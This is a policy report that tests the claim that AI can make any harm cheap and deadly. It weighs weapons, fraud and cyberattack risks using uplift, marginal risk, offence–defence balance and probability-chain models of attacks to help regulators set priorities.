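# Whether AI can make any harm cheap and deadly, and which misuse risks to regulate first

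## The claim, the decision and the terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of the work that used to require trained people. They write software, summarise scientific papers, imitate voices and plan multi-step projects, and they can do this for people who want to cause harm too. The strong claim about where this leads is that AI can make any harm a person can imagine efficient. Seriously injuring other people has usually required skill, helpers and money. If the strong claim is right, AI removes the need for all three, in weapons-making as much as in fraud.

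The idea predates the AI systems that made it urgent. Jack Clark, who had written a paper with 25 colleagues on the dangers of AI well short of human intelligence, predicted in Axios' *When bad AI happens to good people* (2018) that the field would produce easy-to-use software that bad actors could exploit cheaply and without technical expertise. AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about the future of AI, has set out a version based on labour. Large projects have so far needed many people's work, which has held back projects that most people would refuse to join, and even more so those that others would try to stop. Mass killing has been held back for both reasons, but if AI supplies the labour, a handful of willing people could carry it out.

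Official bodies have moved partway towards this view. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a panel of 40 experts warned that novices may be able to use AI maliciously in fraud, social engineering, cybersecurity, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation. That list is long, but it does not cover every imaginable harm. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, the leading AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI's help as a credible concern.

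Governments have to act before anyone settles whether the strong claim is true. Reports that users of Anthropic's models tried to develop biological weapons added to calls for regulation in autumn 2026, but Gonzalez noted in *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (2026) that there is little consensus on what form it should take. Regulators have limited staff and law-making time, and the public will attend to only so many warnings at once. Expertise is even scarcer. The United Nations panel judged that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical knowledge to assess the most capable models. Governments therefore have to decide which misuse risks to regulate first, and whether to put them ahead of harms such as bias and environmental damage.

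The choice is harder because governments must also decide when to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), notes that cheating with AI in education went from negligible to widespread within a year. When a risk grows this quickly, there is little time to react, so preparation matters more. Setting priorities therefore depends partly on guessing which risks will grow fastest.

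### Misuse, malfunction and side effect

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. For example, a caller misuses AI when he imitates a grandson's voice with it to ask the grandmother for money.

A malfunction occurs when the system fails to work as its developer or user intended. For example, someone asks a chatbot in good faith how much of a medicine to take, and the chatbot gives the wrong dose.

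A side effect is a harm caused by ordinary use, when the system works as intended and nobody means any harm. For example, a chatbot gives a family a good holiday itinerary, but the data centre running it uses electricity and water.

Bengio and colleagues similarly divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society. This last category includes much of what "side effect" covers here. This report uses "side effect" to avoid confusion with the European Union's AI Act, which uses "systemic risk" for large-scale risks from the most capable models, and these can include misuse.

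Bias is mostly a side effect. A hiring tool that learned from a company's past decisions might rank women lower because the company's managers used to do so. Nobody at the company set out to discriminate by means of the tool, which reproduces those decisions as its makers built it to do. The 2025 edition classes bias as a malfunction, among the harms that can occur even when users intend none. That label makes sense where a developer has promised equal treatment and the product fails to deliver it, but it matters less to a regulator than the fact that there is no attacker.

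Environmental harm fits the description better. The 2025 edition lists it under systemic risks. Computing for AI consumes growing amounts of energy, water and raw materials, whether the user's purpose is harmless or criminal.

These categories sometimes overlap. An employer who picked a tool because it screens out a particular group would be misusing it. Misuse can also harm some groups more than others. For example, the United Nations panel found that AI-generated sexual images disproportionately harm women and children.

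Even so, a regulator who weighs biological weapons against biased hiring is comparing different kinds of problem. People who misuse AI hide, adapt to rules and in most cases are already breaking the law, whereas a company with a biased hiring tool is easy to find and usually wants to comply. Side effects happen every day, so an auditor can compare how a tool ranks men and women, and a meter can record how much electricity is used. Some misuse, especially fraud, is also frequent enough to count. The risk of a catastrophe that has never happened can only be estimated from experiments, models and argument. The harms are also measured in different units, such as deaths, lost jobs or tonnes of carbon.

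The evidence on different harms is also spread across different reports. Bengio and colleagues left bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability, and they present their work as a complement to broader assessments such as the UN panel's. The 2026 edition therefore has chapters on weapons and cyberattacks but none on discrimination or energy use. These omissions reflect a choice of scope and shouldn't be read as a judgement that the omitted harms are smaller.

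### Uplift and marginal risk

Much of the disagreement about misuse arises because people compare AI with different things. Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with the means they already have, such as a search engine.

Suppose a swindler wants to forge a letter from a bank in a language he knows badly. With a search engine and a dictionary, he needs an afternoon to write a letter that one reader in a hundred believes. If he uses a chatbot, the letter takes ten minutes and one reader in twenty believes it. His uplift is a fivefold gain in success for much less effort. An experienced forger who is a native speaker might gain almost nothing from the same chatbot, so a figure for uplift means little unless it specifies the user.

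The marginal risk of a model or a release is the risk it adds to what would exist without it. If another company now releases a chatbot that writes the letter equally well, the swindler gains nothing new. The new chatbot's marginal risk is about zero, even though either chatbot would give him a large uplift over his dictionary.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a method of risk assessment on this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how far models with downloadable parameters raise the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models and from older tools such as web search. They examined seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that in most cases earlier studies had not made this comparison clearly. They attributed part of the disagreement among researchers to this gap, since studies had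 examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions. Their evidence concerns models that are now long out of date, but their approach has lasted better. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* records a broad consensus in favour of judging openness by its marginal risk, that is, by how much it raises or lowers risk.

A regulator who looks only at marginal risk can miss a large total increase, because the baseline rises with every release. If ten successive models each raise some risk by 10%, it ends up more than two and a half times as large, but an official who examined them one at a time might never have found much to object to. An uplift study, which compares people who have an AI model with people who have, for instance, only the internet, can avoid this problem. If researchers keep the second group's tools the same from year to year, they can measure the total change.

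### Dual use, CBRN and open-weight models

A technology is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Vaccine research is the usual example. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help to create a biological weapon. Security testing is also dual use, because an attacker could exploit the weaknesses that a company pays specialists to find in its own network. A rule against the ability would take it away from vaccine makers and defenders too, which is why so many proposals concern who may use a capability and under what supervision.

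CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and officials use the abbreviation for weapons and materials that could cause mass harm. The label is convenient, but the obstacles to making a nuclear weapon have little in common with the obstacles to making a biological one. Bengio and colleagues devote a section to only the biological and chemical risks. CBRN does not include cyberattacks.

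An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, which include the "weights", are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. A closed model stays under its developer's control, and customers use it through an interface the developer can monitor. People often call open-weight models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most such releases leave out the data and software used to train the model. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that makes some of the leading open-weight models.

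A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards, because copies remain on other people's machines. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. Safeguards, meaning a developer's measures to stop or detect harmful use, depend heavily on control over the model. The developer of a closed model can block an account, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Open-weight models also have real benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, a university can study its inner workings, and a small firm can adapt it to a language that the large developers neglect.

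Even when the most capable models are open, the largest need substantial computing power and technical skill to run and adapt, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. That counts against the strong claim, at least for a while, but the delay may be short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year or less.

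### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

Present AI systems can carry out long tasks as agents, and open-weight models follow the best closed ones by some months. Both facts bear on misuse. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little or no human oversight. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to late 2025, wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. The United Nations panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can manage doubled every four to seven months. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail depend on the measure. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many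 tests, and in October put the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had earlier put the cyber lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 standard tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones, which suggests that public tests somewhat overstate how capable open models are. If the pattern holds, any of these figures would mean that a dangerous ability that first appears behind a developer's safeguards could be available without them in less than a year. AISI cautions that the pattern may not hold, because some closed models made unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026.

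### The order of work

The first question is whether AI makes every kind of harm easy to cause. If it did, ranking misuse risks would make little sense, and the debate would be about limits on AI in general. If AI makes some harms much easier and leaves others nearly as hard as before, a regulator can gain a great deal by finding out which harms become easier. To do that, the regulator needs to estimate separately what AI adds to the threats of biological attack, cyberattack, fraud, and chemical and conventional weapons.

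Bias and environmental harm need to be measured as carefully as catastrophic risks. Otherwise, a ranking of harms would mostly reflect where researchers had spent their time. The choice of rules comes after the ranking and can change the order in which a regulator acts, because there may be no workable way to control a grave risk, while a lesser one may be easy to reduce.

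## Testing the claim that AI can make any harm cheap

People who expect AI to make harm cheap usually argue from three premises to a conclusion:

1. Doing great harm takes skilled work.
2. AI makes skilled work cheap.
3. More people wish to do great harm than can do it now.
4. So, as AI spreads, people will do more great harm.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the views of speakers in the AI risk debate into chains of premises. It records a similar argument from three of them, who say that some people want to cause as much harm as possible, that AI gives these people cheaper and more effective means, and that they could therefore cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

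The conclusion does not follow without two more premises. The first is that no other obstacle remains once skill is easy to get, because easier access to skill helps an attacker only if a lack of skill was holding him back. The second is that defence does not improve as fast as attack, because a cheaper attack may also fail more often if the people it threatens have become better at stopping it. Most of the serious disagreement is about these two premises.

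### What holds attackers back

The argument predates chatbots. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared twentieth-century weapons with the technologies he expected in the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large. Joy thought that small groups and even individuals could abuse genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because these would need neither big facilities nor rare materials. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He feared it all the more because, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, organisms and some machines might copy themselves and keep spreading after their makers had lost control of them.

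In 2000, Joy thought it quite likely that engineers would achieve the breakthrough needed for "assemblers", machines that could build almost any product molecule by molecule, within 20 years. They had not done so by 2020. Joy had treated a manufacturing problem as if it were mainly a lack of knowledge, and the argument about AI can go wrong in the same way.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contains a more dramatic version of this claim, in which each new technology increases the harm one person can do, but its nuclear example doesn't fit. In its series, someone with a rock might have harmed five people, someone with a bomb a few hundred years ago 100, and someone with a nuclear weapon in 1945 about 250,000. If AI outdoes every earlier tool, the series ends with one person able to harm all of humanity. But no individual could have made or bought the 1945 weapon, so its number of victims doesn't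 show how much harm one person could do. As Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), only states are thought ever to have had nuclear weapons.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In his thought experiment, "easy nukes", anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this and tries to keep it secret. But he cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. The government could close the physics departments, but the students would wonder why and some would work it out.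 Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and put whole populations under constant surveillance after the first cities were destroyed.

In the real world, a lone attacker with perfect advice still lacks the rare material for a nuclear weapon, such as enriched uranium. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* credits a robust non-proliferation regime with keeping nuclear weapons to nine states. It warns that AI will affect the race between technologies that help states build such weapons and technologies that help others detect the work, which is a reason to worry about governments.

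Nuclear weapons are therefore a counterexample to the claim that AI can make any harm cheap. Even if expertise cost nothing, enrichment and large-scale manufacturing would keep them expensive. Choussat concedes this exception, despite arguing in *AI and Cheap Weapons* that AI will spread the means of mass destruction widely.

Choussat distinguishes weapons whose cost lies mostly in expertise from weapons whose cost lies mostly in materials. A fuller sorting has five obstacles:

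| Main obstacle | Example | What cheap AI work changes |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A scam in a language the swindler writes badly | AI removes most of the obstacle |
| Physical materials | A nuclear weapon | Very little for an individual |
| Practised skill | Delicate laboratory work | AI can advise at each step, but a person still has to do the work |
| Delivery | An attack on a guarded building | AI can help with planning, but the guards are still there |
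| Willingness | Repression that needs thousands of people to obey orders | AI can replace people who might refuse |

Most grave harms involve several of these obstacles. These harms depend on a harm chain, a sequence of steps that must all succeed for the harm to occur, so an attacker who gets past one obstacle may be no closer to success.

The best historical evidence for the argument is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people. The cult also tried to make biological weapons and failed. Choussat attributes this failure to its poor understanding of what it was working with, and thinks expert help would have made its weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. That estimate can't be tested, but the cult had money, facilities, time and the intent to kill, and expertise seems to have been what it lacked.

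### How cheap skilled work becomes

A follow-up post, *Falling AI Costs* (2025), explains why Choussat expects "proliferation by default", the spread of weapons-capable AI unless governments step in. It compares AI with cryptography. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000 for each of its codebreaking machines, about $1 million in today's money. For about three decades after the war, serious work on codes required special hardware or computers costing millions, and the US government kept a near-monopoly. In the late 1970s academics published strong methods of their own. Personal computers then became powerful enough to run them, and by the end of the century the government had lost control. Choussat does not regret this, because encryption mostly protects people, but the same loss of control would be a disaster if the technology mostly helped attackers.

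AI is on a similar path. Developers spend more and more on their most advanced models, but the cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability keeps falling because better algorithms need less computing. Choussat uses an estimate that training an AI to match human scientific reasoning would take 10^35 computing operations, roughly ten billion times what GPT-4 required. A leading developer could afford this in the early 2030s, and by the end of the next decade the cost would fall to single-digit millions of dollars. These dates are extrapolations, and the computing estimate is a rough upper limit.

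The dates matter less than they seem to, because an attacker doesn't have to train a model. He can wait some months for an open-weight model with the same ability and pay only to run it. Choussat adds that people may steal or sell models.

Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that falling costs also help the largest investors in computing, who use the gains to build more capable models. The leading developers should therefore have better models by the time a dangerous ability becomes cheap. How reassuring this is depends on whether those models can protect people from the older ones.

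The premise that AI makes skilled work cheap is most plausible for work done on a computer, which an AI agent can do itself. In a laboratory or workshop, a person has to do the work, and some of the skill it takes is tacit knowledge, which is learned by practice and which written instructions don't fully convey. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, who heads Anthropic and so sells the technology he is warning about, expects AI to overcome much of this difficulty. He warns that a model could act like technical support, guiding a person of average ability through a long process over weeks or months and helping whenever something went wrong.

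He also describes how sceptics have changed their argument. In 2023 they said that anyone could find the same information with Google. Amodei replies that Google never supplied certain key steps or the practical know-how, and that by the end of that year models gave more help than Google with some steps. Sceptics then said that models gave theoretical information but could not help with a whole project. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

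If the chance without AI was tiny, tripling it can still leave it small. The figure also comes from tests, because nobody has observed how often real attackers succeed. Still, it is evidence against the view that AI adds nothing. The premise is therefore partly true for hands-on work, and how far it holds has to be measured separately for each harm.

### How many people would do it

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one. More precisely, the hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states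 cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, or reliably solve global problems together. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world economic output lasting over a decade.

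The more damage a single attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still endanger the world. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people, working for a year, could build one bulky nuclear device of modest power. Most cities would probably survive. He then imagines that the same team could spend the year making a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Civilisation would probably end within a few years. So a harm that spreads by itself does not have to be cheap to threaten civilisation, as long as a small group could cause it.

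For less destructive weapons, the danger grows with the number of people who can use them. If each person has a small chance of wanting to destroy a city, a large enough group of capable people will almost certainly include some who do. Amodei adds that the people who can do great harm today are probably less likely than average to want to. Someone able to release a plague has probably spent years in education and has a promising career to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei fears that AI will give an expert's ability to an unstable person who could never have completed the training.

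Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people could carry out a catastrophic attack, and that each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in any year. On average, there would be one attempt every thousand years. If AI gave the same ability to ten million people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of trying, there would be ten attempts a year. Attempts would become 10,000 times as frequent with only 1,000 times as many capable people, because the newcomers are more likely to try.

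The result depends heavily on the share of people who would try, and there is little evidence for estimating it. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that this share may be small. Unstable people may lack the patience for a project that takes months, even with an AI guiding them. A biological weapon could also infect its maker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He replies that motives change, and that ideological terrorists do plan patiently, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he considers the risk serious over several years and millions of people.

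Bostrom's examples, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, support the reply. Both groups tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. The premise that more people wish to do great harm than can do it therefore holds for at least a few organised groups, and a few are enough if one attack can kill millions. Many people have always been willing to commit fraud, but nobody can say with much confidence how many individuals want to kill on that scale.

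### When defenders have AI too

The main objection to the whole argument is that defenders will have AI too. If a criminal can use AI to search a hospital's software for flaws, the company that wrote the software can search it first. Researchers discuss this in terms of the offence–defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more when both spend the same amount.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, define the balance mathematically. They write F(A, D) for the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. To measure the balance, they choose a level of success, find the smallest A that achieves it against a given D, and divide D by that A. If a country needs forces worth $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million, the ratio is one third. A higher ratio would mean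 an easier attack. A common earlier definition implied that the ratio stays the same at any scale, so the country would need $6 million if its neighbour spent $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio can change when both sides spend more.

Their simplest example is a border wall. Half a wall does little good because attackers go round it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and the German army exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. Their models of land invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws follow the same pattern. As both sides invest more, attackers gain at first because they can exploit the gaps in a thin defence, but defenders gain later as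 they close the last gaps. AI acts like extra investment because it multiplies the flaws each side can find.

In a toy example, an attacker and a defender separately search a program with 100 flaws. Each has the same chance of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If both find 10% of the flaws, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender missed. If AI raises both rates to 50%, that number rises to 25, and at 99% it falls to about one. Equal improvements therefore make the defender's position much worse before they make it better. If the defender can fix only half of the flaws it finds, its position only gets worse. The attacker can then expect to have about 38 usable flaws when both sides find half, and about 50 when both find nearly all.

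Repair may indeed be the weak point. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected firms access to a model very good at finding flaws. Within six months, these firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese firms, with the largest increase for high-impact flaws. Anthropic reports that its partners found far more flaws than they have disclosed, which suggests that fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. These firms also had a head start, which will end once attackers have comparable models.

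Experts who expect attackers to have the advantage point out that an attacker needs one success while a defender must stop every attempt. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that experts in early polling leaned towards expecting an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a direct test, in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems in live contests. The difference between how often agents broke in and how often they defended successfully was not statistically significant when a defence counted only if the system also stayed in service. The contests lasted 15 minutes, which was too short for the agents to complete longer attacks reliably, and real attackers may have months. The experiment shows that an advantage for attackers is not inevitable, but it provides little evidence about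 longer attacks.

The balance also differs between kinds of harm. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence follows their pattern. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Amodei's reason is that a disease spreads by itself, while defenders must quickly organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. He is more hopeful about computer security, where defence might keep up with attack if people invest in it properly.

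History gives some grounds for calm. Since the 1970s the price of computing has fallen roughly ten-million-fold, yet hackers still operate on the internet without having taken it over. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's people who die in war each year varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-term trend, even though armies went from swords to nuclear weapons. This may be because every state is both an attacker and a defender, so a technology that favours attack does not necessarily favour any one state.

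This evidence is weaker than it looks. Deaths in war depend on politics and alliances as well as on weapons. Some inventions have greatly shifted the balance between attack and defense, as cannon did when they made castles obsolete. The explanation also concerns states, whereas a lone killer who expects to die has nothing to defend, and rapid-fire guns have greatly increased the number of people such a killer can shoot. Finally, a certain kind of catastrophe may be missing from the record only because it is rare.

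Equal gains for attackers and defenders can also leave many people worse off. A bank with a large security team can use a new model within days, but a village school may have no one who knows the model exists. If AI makes attackers faster, the school is in more danger even though the bank is safer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that the costs of organising a good defence fall unevenly, and warns that well-resourced defenders may gain while weaker organisations and states fall further behind. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes judging a new AI system by its effect on society as a whole, instead of on one attacker and one defender. That measure is more useful to a regulator, who is responsible for protecting both the school and the bank.

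Giving everyone the same AI model does not solve this problem. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that an open-weight release can narrow the gap between privileged and less privileged users. The same release can make defenders, sophisticated attackers and opportunists all more capable. Defenders still need computing power, data, trained staff and a workflow that uses the AI model.

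### AI as normal technology

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor, have made the most developed case against alarm. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as an important technology that people can manage in familiar ways. They base their argument about misuse on the offence–defence balance rather than on slow adoption, which is the basis of their argument about jobs. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they state that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI.

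Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that a model lacks the context it would need to prevent misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a swindler. The harm comes from combining many innocent tasks, and the model receives only one of them. A developer who tries to prevent misuse inside the model will therefore either block useful work or fail to stop determined attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes.

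Attackers still have to get past defences outside the model, such as email filters and secure browsers. Security specialists have spent decades adapting these to human attackers and can adapt them again. Defenders also know their systems better than outsiders do and can test them before anyone attacks. Automated tools for finding software flaws have exceeded human ability for years and are free to download, and defenders have made them a standard part of security work. If governments restricted AI to keep it from attackers, determined attackers could train their own tools while defenders went without.

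Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk during the change, and they recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. For biological attacks, they point to the steps that remain after AI has supplied the information, which are obtaining materials, gaining access to equipment and applying practical know-how. Governments can make each of these steps harder without controlling AI.

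This reasoning is persuasive for harms that are frequent and survivable. Email filters improved because their makers saw millions of fraudulent messages and learned from the ones that got through. Nobody can learn this way from a pandemic that kills millions the first time. The email example also favours the sceptics, because a person who asks for help with stage after stage of making a weapon reveals far more about their purpose than one who asks for a persuasive letter.

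Their optimism also depends on protective work that governments have mostly not done, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the record underwhelming. Derek Thompson, the writer to whom their second essay replies, doubts that past technologies are a good guide, because AI develops abilities that surprise even its makers. If he is right, defenders may have to prepare for an attack that nobody has yet thought of. The sceptics show that AI need not lead to catastrophe if governments and companies strengthen their defences in time, but someone can accept that and still worry that they won't.

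### Which version of the claim survives

AI cannot make every harm cheap, because some harms require materials that advice cannot supply. Concern about catastrophe is still justified if AI makes even one catastrophic harm much easier to cause.

The narrower claim, about at least one harm, is much harder to refute. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample to the claim about every harm, but a sceptic of the narrower claim would have to rule out every possible catastrophe, including those that depend on future inventions. Bostrom regards his own hypothesis as an open question and thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. The narrower claim is also less useful to a government, because someone can believe it without knowing which harm to regulate.

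Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how AI might cause a catastrophe without any single catastrophic attack. AI could bring cyberattacks, disinformation, wider access to weapons and greater inequality, and each could make the others worse until together they amount to a catastrophe. For example, disinformation might weaken public trust when a government needs people to follow its advice during an epidemic. Bales aims only to show that this is plausible enough to study, and deliberately leaves out ways AI could help defenders. His argument is a reason to look for links between harms, but he does not estimate how likely the outcome is.

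The claim is better supported for ordinary crime. AI already lowers the cost of crimes whose main obstacles are getting information and doing routine skilled work, such as many scams and attacks on poorly defended computers, and many people are willing to commit them. People whose defences improve slowest are the most exposed.

AI could make mass killing possible for people who cannot manage it today if three conditions hold: expertise is the main thing they lack, AI can supply enough of it, and defenders cannot respond in time. Nobody has shown that any harm yet meets all three. Bostrom, Amodei and Choussat all propose biological attack as a candidate.

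## Estimating what AI adds to a threat

To judge how close a particular harm comes to meeting those three conditions, analysts estimate its risk twice, once for attackers without AI and once for attackers who have it. They usually start from the same formula:

risk = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

If swindlers try a fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000, the expected harm is $100,000 a year. AI can raise any of these three numbers by bringing in new swindlers or letting existing ones work faster, by making each attempt more convincing, or by helping swindlers take more from each victim.

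*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare the thresholds at which AI developers promise extra safeguards. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what an AI model can do, while Google DeepMind's refers to the extra harm a model would lead to, so outsiders cannot easily tell which is stricter. The paper translates such wording into expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, it subtracts the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it, then adds up the differences.

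### Chains of steps

The probability of success is hard to guess in one go, because most attackers have to get through a harm chain. Analysts therefore estimate the steps separately and multiply:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is a conditional probability, the chance that an attacker who has completed all the earlier steps will complete that one. Suppose half of the people who try are experts with a 90% chance of passing each of five steps, and the other half are novices with a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying five of these averages gives about 3%. But about 59% of the experts and almost none of the novices complete all five steps, so the true rate is about 30%. The 3% estimate is too low because it uses 50% for the later steps, when nearly everyone who reaches them is an expert.

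AI creates a similar problem, because an AI model that is good at one step is often good at the others too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models treat their numbers as independent. Accounting for the relationships between them takes a lot of work, since a risk model with ten numbers has 45 pairs that might be related.

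The formula also changes if an attacker can get past a step in several ways. If he can try every route, and failing at one makes failure at the others no more likely, he fails at the step only when all the routes fail:

p(step) = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₘ)

Here each r is the chance that one route works. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give the attacker a 19% chance that at least one works. An analyst who considers only one of them will estimate about half the actual chance of completing the step. In practice, the routes may fail for a shared reason, such as a lack of money, and then the second adds less. Sometimes trying one route rules out the rest, for instance by alerting the victim. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate case, in which the attacker's chance depends on the route he picks.

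### When AI helps with only some steps

Take a chain of five steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and suppose that AI raises two of them to 0.9:

- without AI: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031, or about 3%
- with AI: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.101, or about 10%

The attacker's chance has risen by a factor of 3.24, although AI did nothing for three of the five steps.

Now make one of the steps that AI does not help with much harder, with a chance of only 0.01:

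- without AI: 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0006, or about 0.06%
- with AI: 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.002, or about 0.2%

The factor is still 3.24, because the hard step appears in both lines and cancels out. AI therefore roughly triples an attacker's chances in both chains, so the factor alone doesn't show how dangerous either chain is.

The bottleneck therefore still stops nearly all attempts, but AI's help triples the share that succeed. If each success killed a million people, the expected deaths per attempt would rise from about 600 to about 2,000.

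The protection also lasts only as long as the step stays hard. If AI found ten independent ways past it, each with the same 1% chance of working, the attacker's chance at that step would rise to almost 10% and his chance of completing the chain to about 2%. Anterola and colleagues similarly note that steps needing physical work or practised skill hold attackers back now, but automation may turn some of them into problems that AI can help with. Somebody therefore has to keep checking which steps are still hard.

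Other analysts estimate cost instead of probability. Suppose an attack costs $100,000: $60,000 for information work, such as research and planning, and $40,000 for equipment and materials. If AI does the information work for a tenth of the price, that part falls to $6,000 and the total to $46,000. Even if the information work were free, the attack would still cost $40,000. This result favours the sceptics, because a tenfold fall in the price of information work only roughly halves the cost of the attack.

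However, neither calculation includes the number of attempts. A group with a fixed budget can now try more than twice as often, and some people who could never have found $100,000 can find $46,000. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year at the chain with the hard step. One succeeds about every 16 years without AI, and about every five years with AI's help on two steps. If attempts also rise tenfold, about two succeed every year. That is 32 times the original rate, even though the hard step still stops 99% of the attackers who reach it and the equipment still costs $40,000.

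The newcomers may be less competent. If each of the extra 900 attempts has only a tenth of the others' chance of success, one attack succeeds about every two and a half years. That is far below two a year, but still almost twice the rate for the original attackers with AI.

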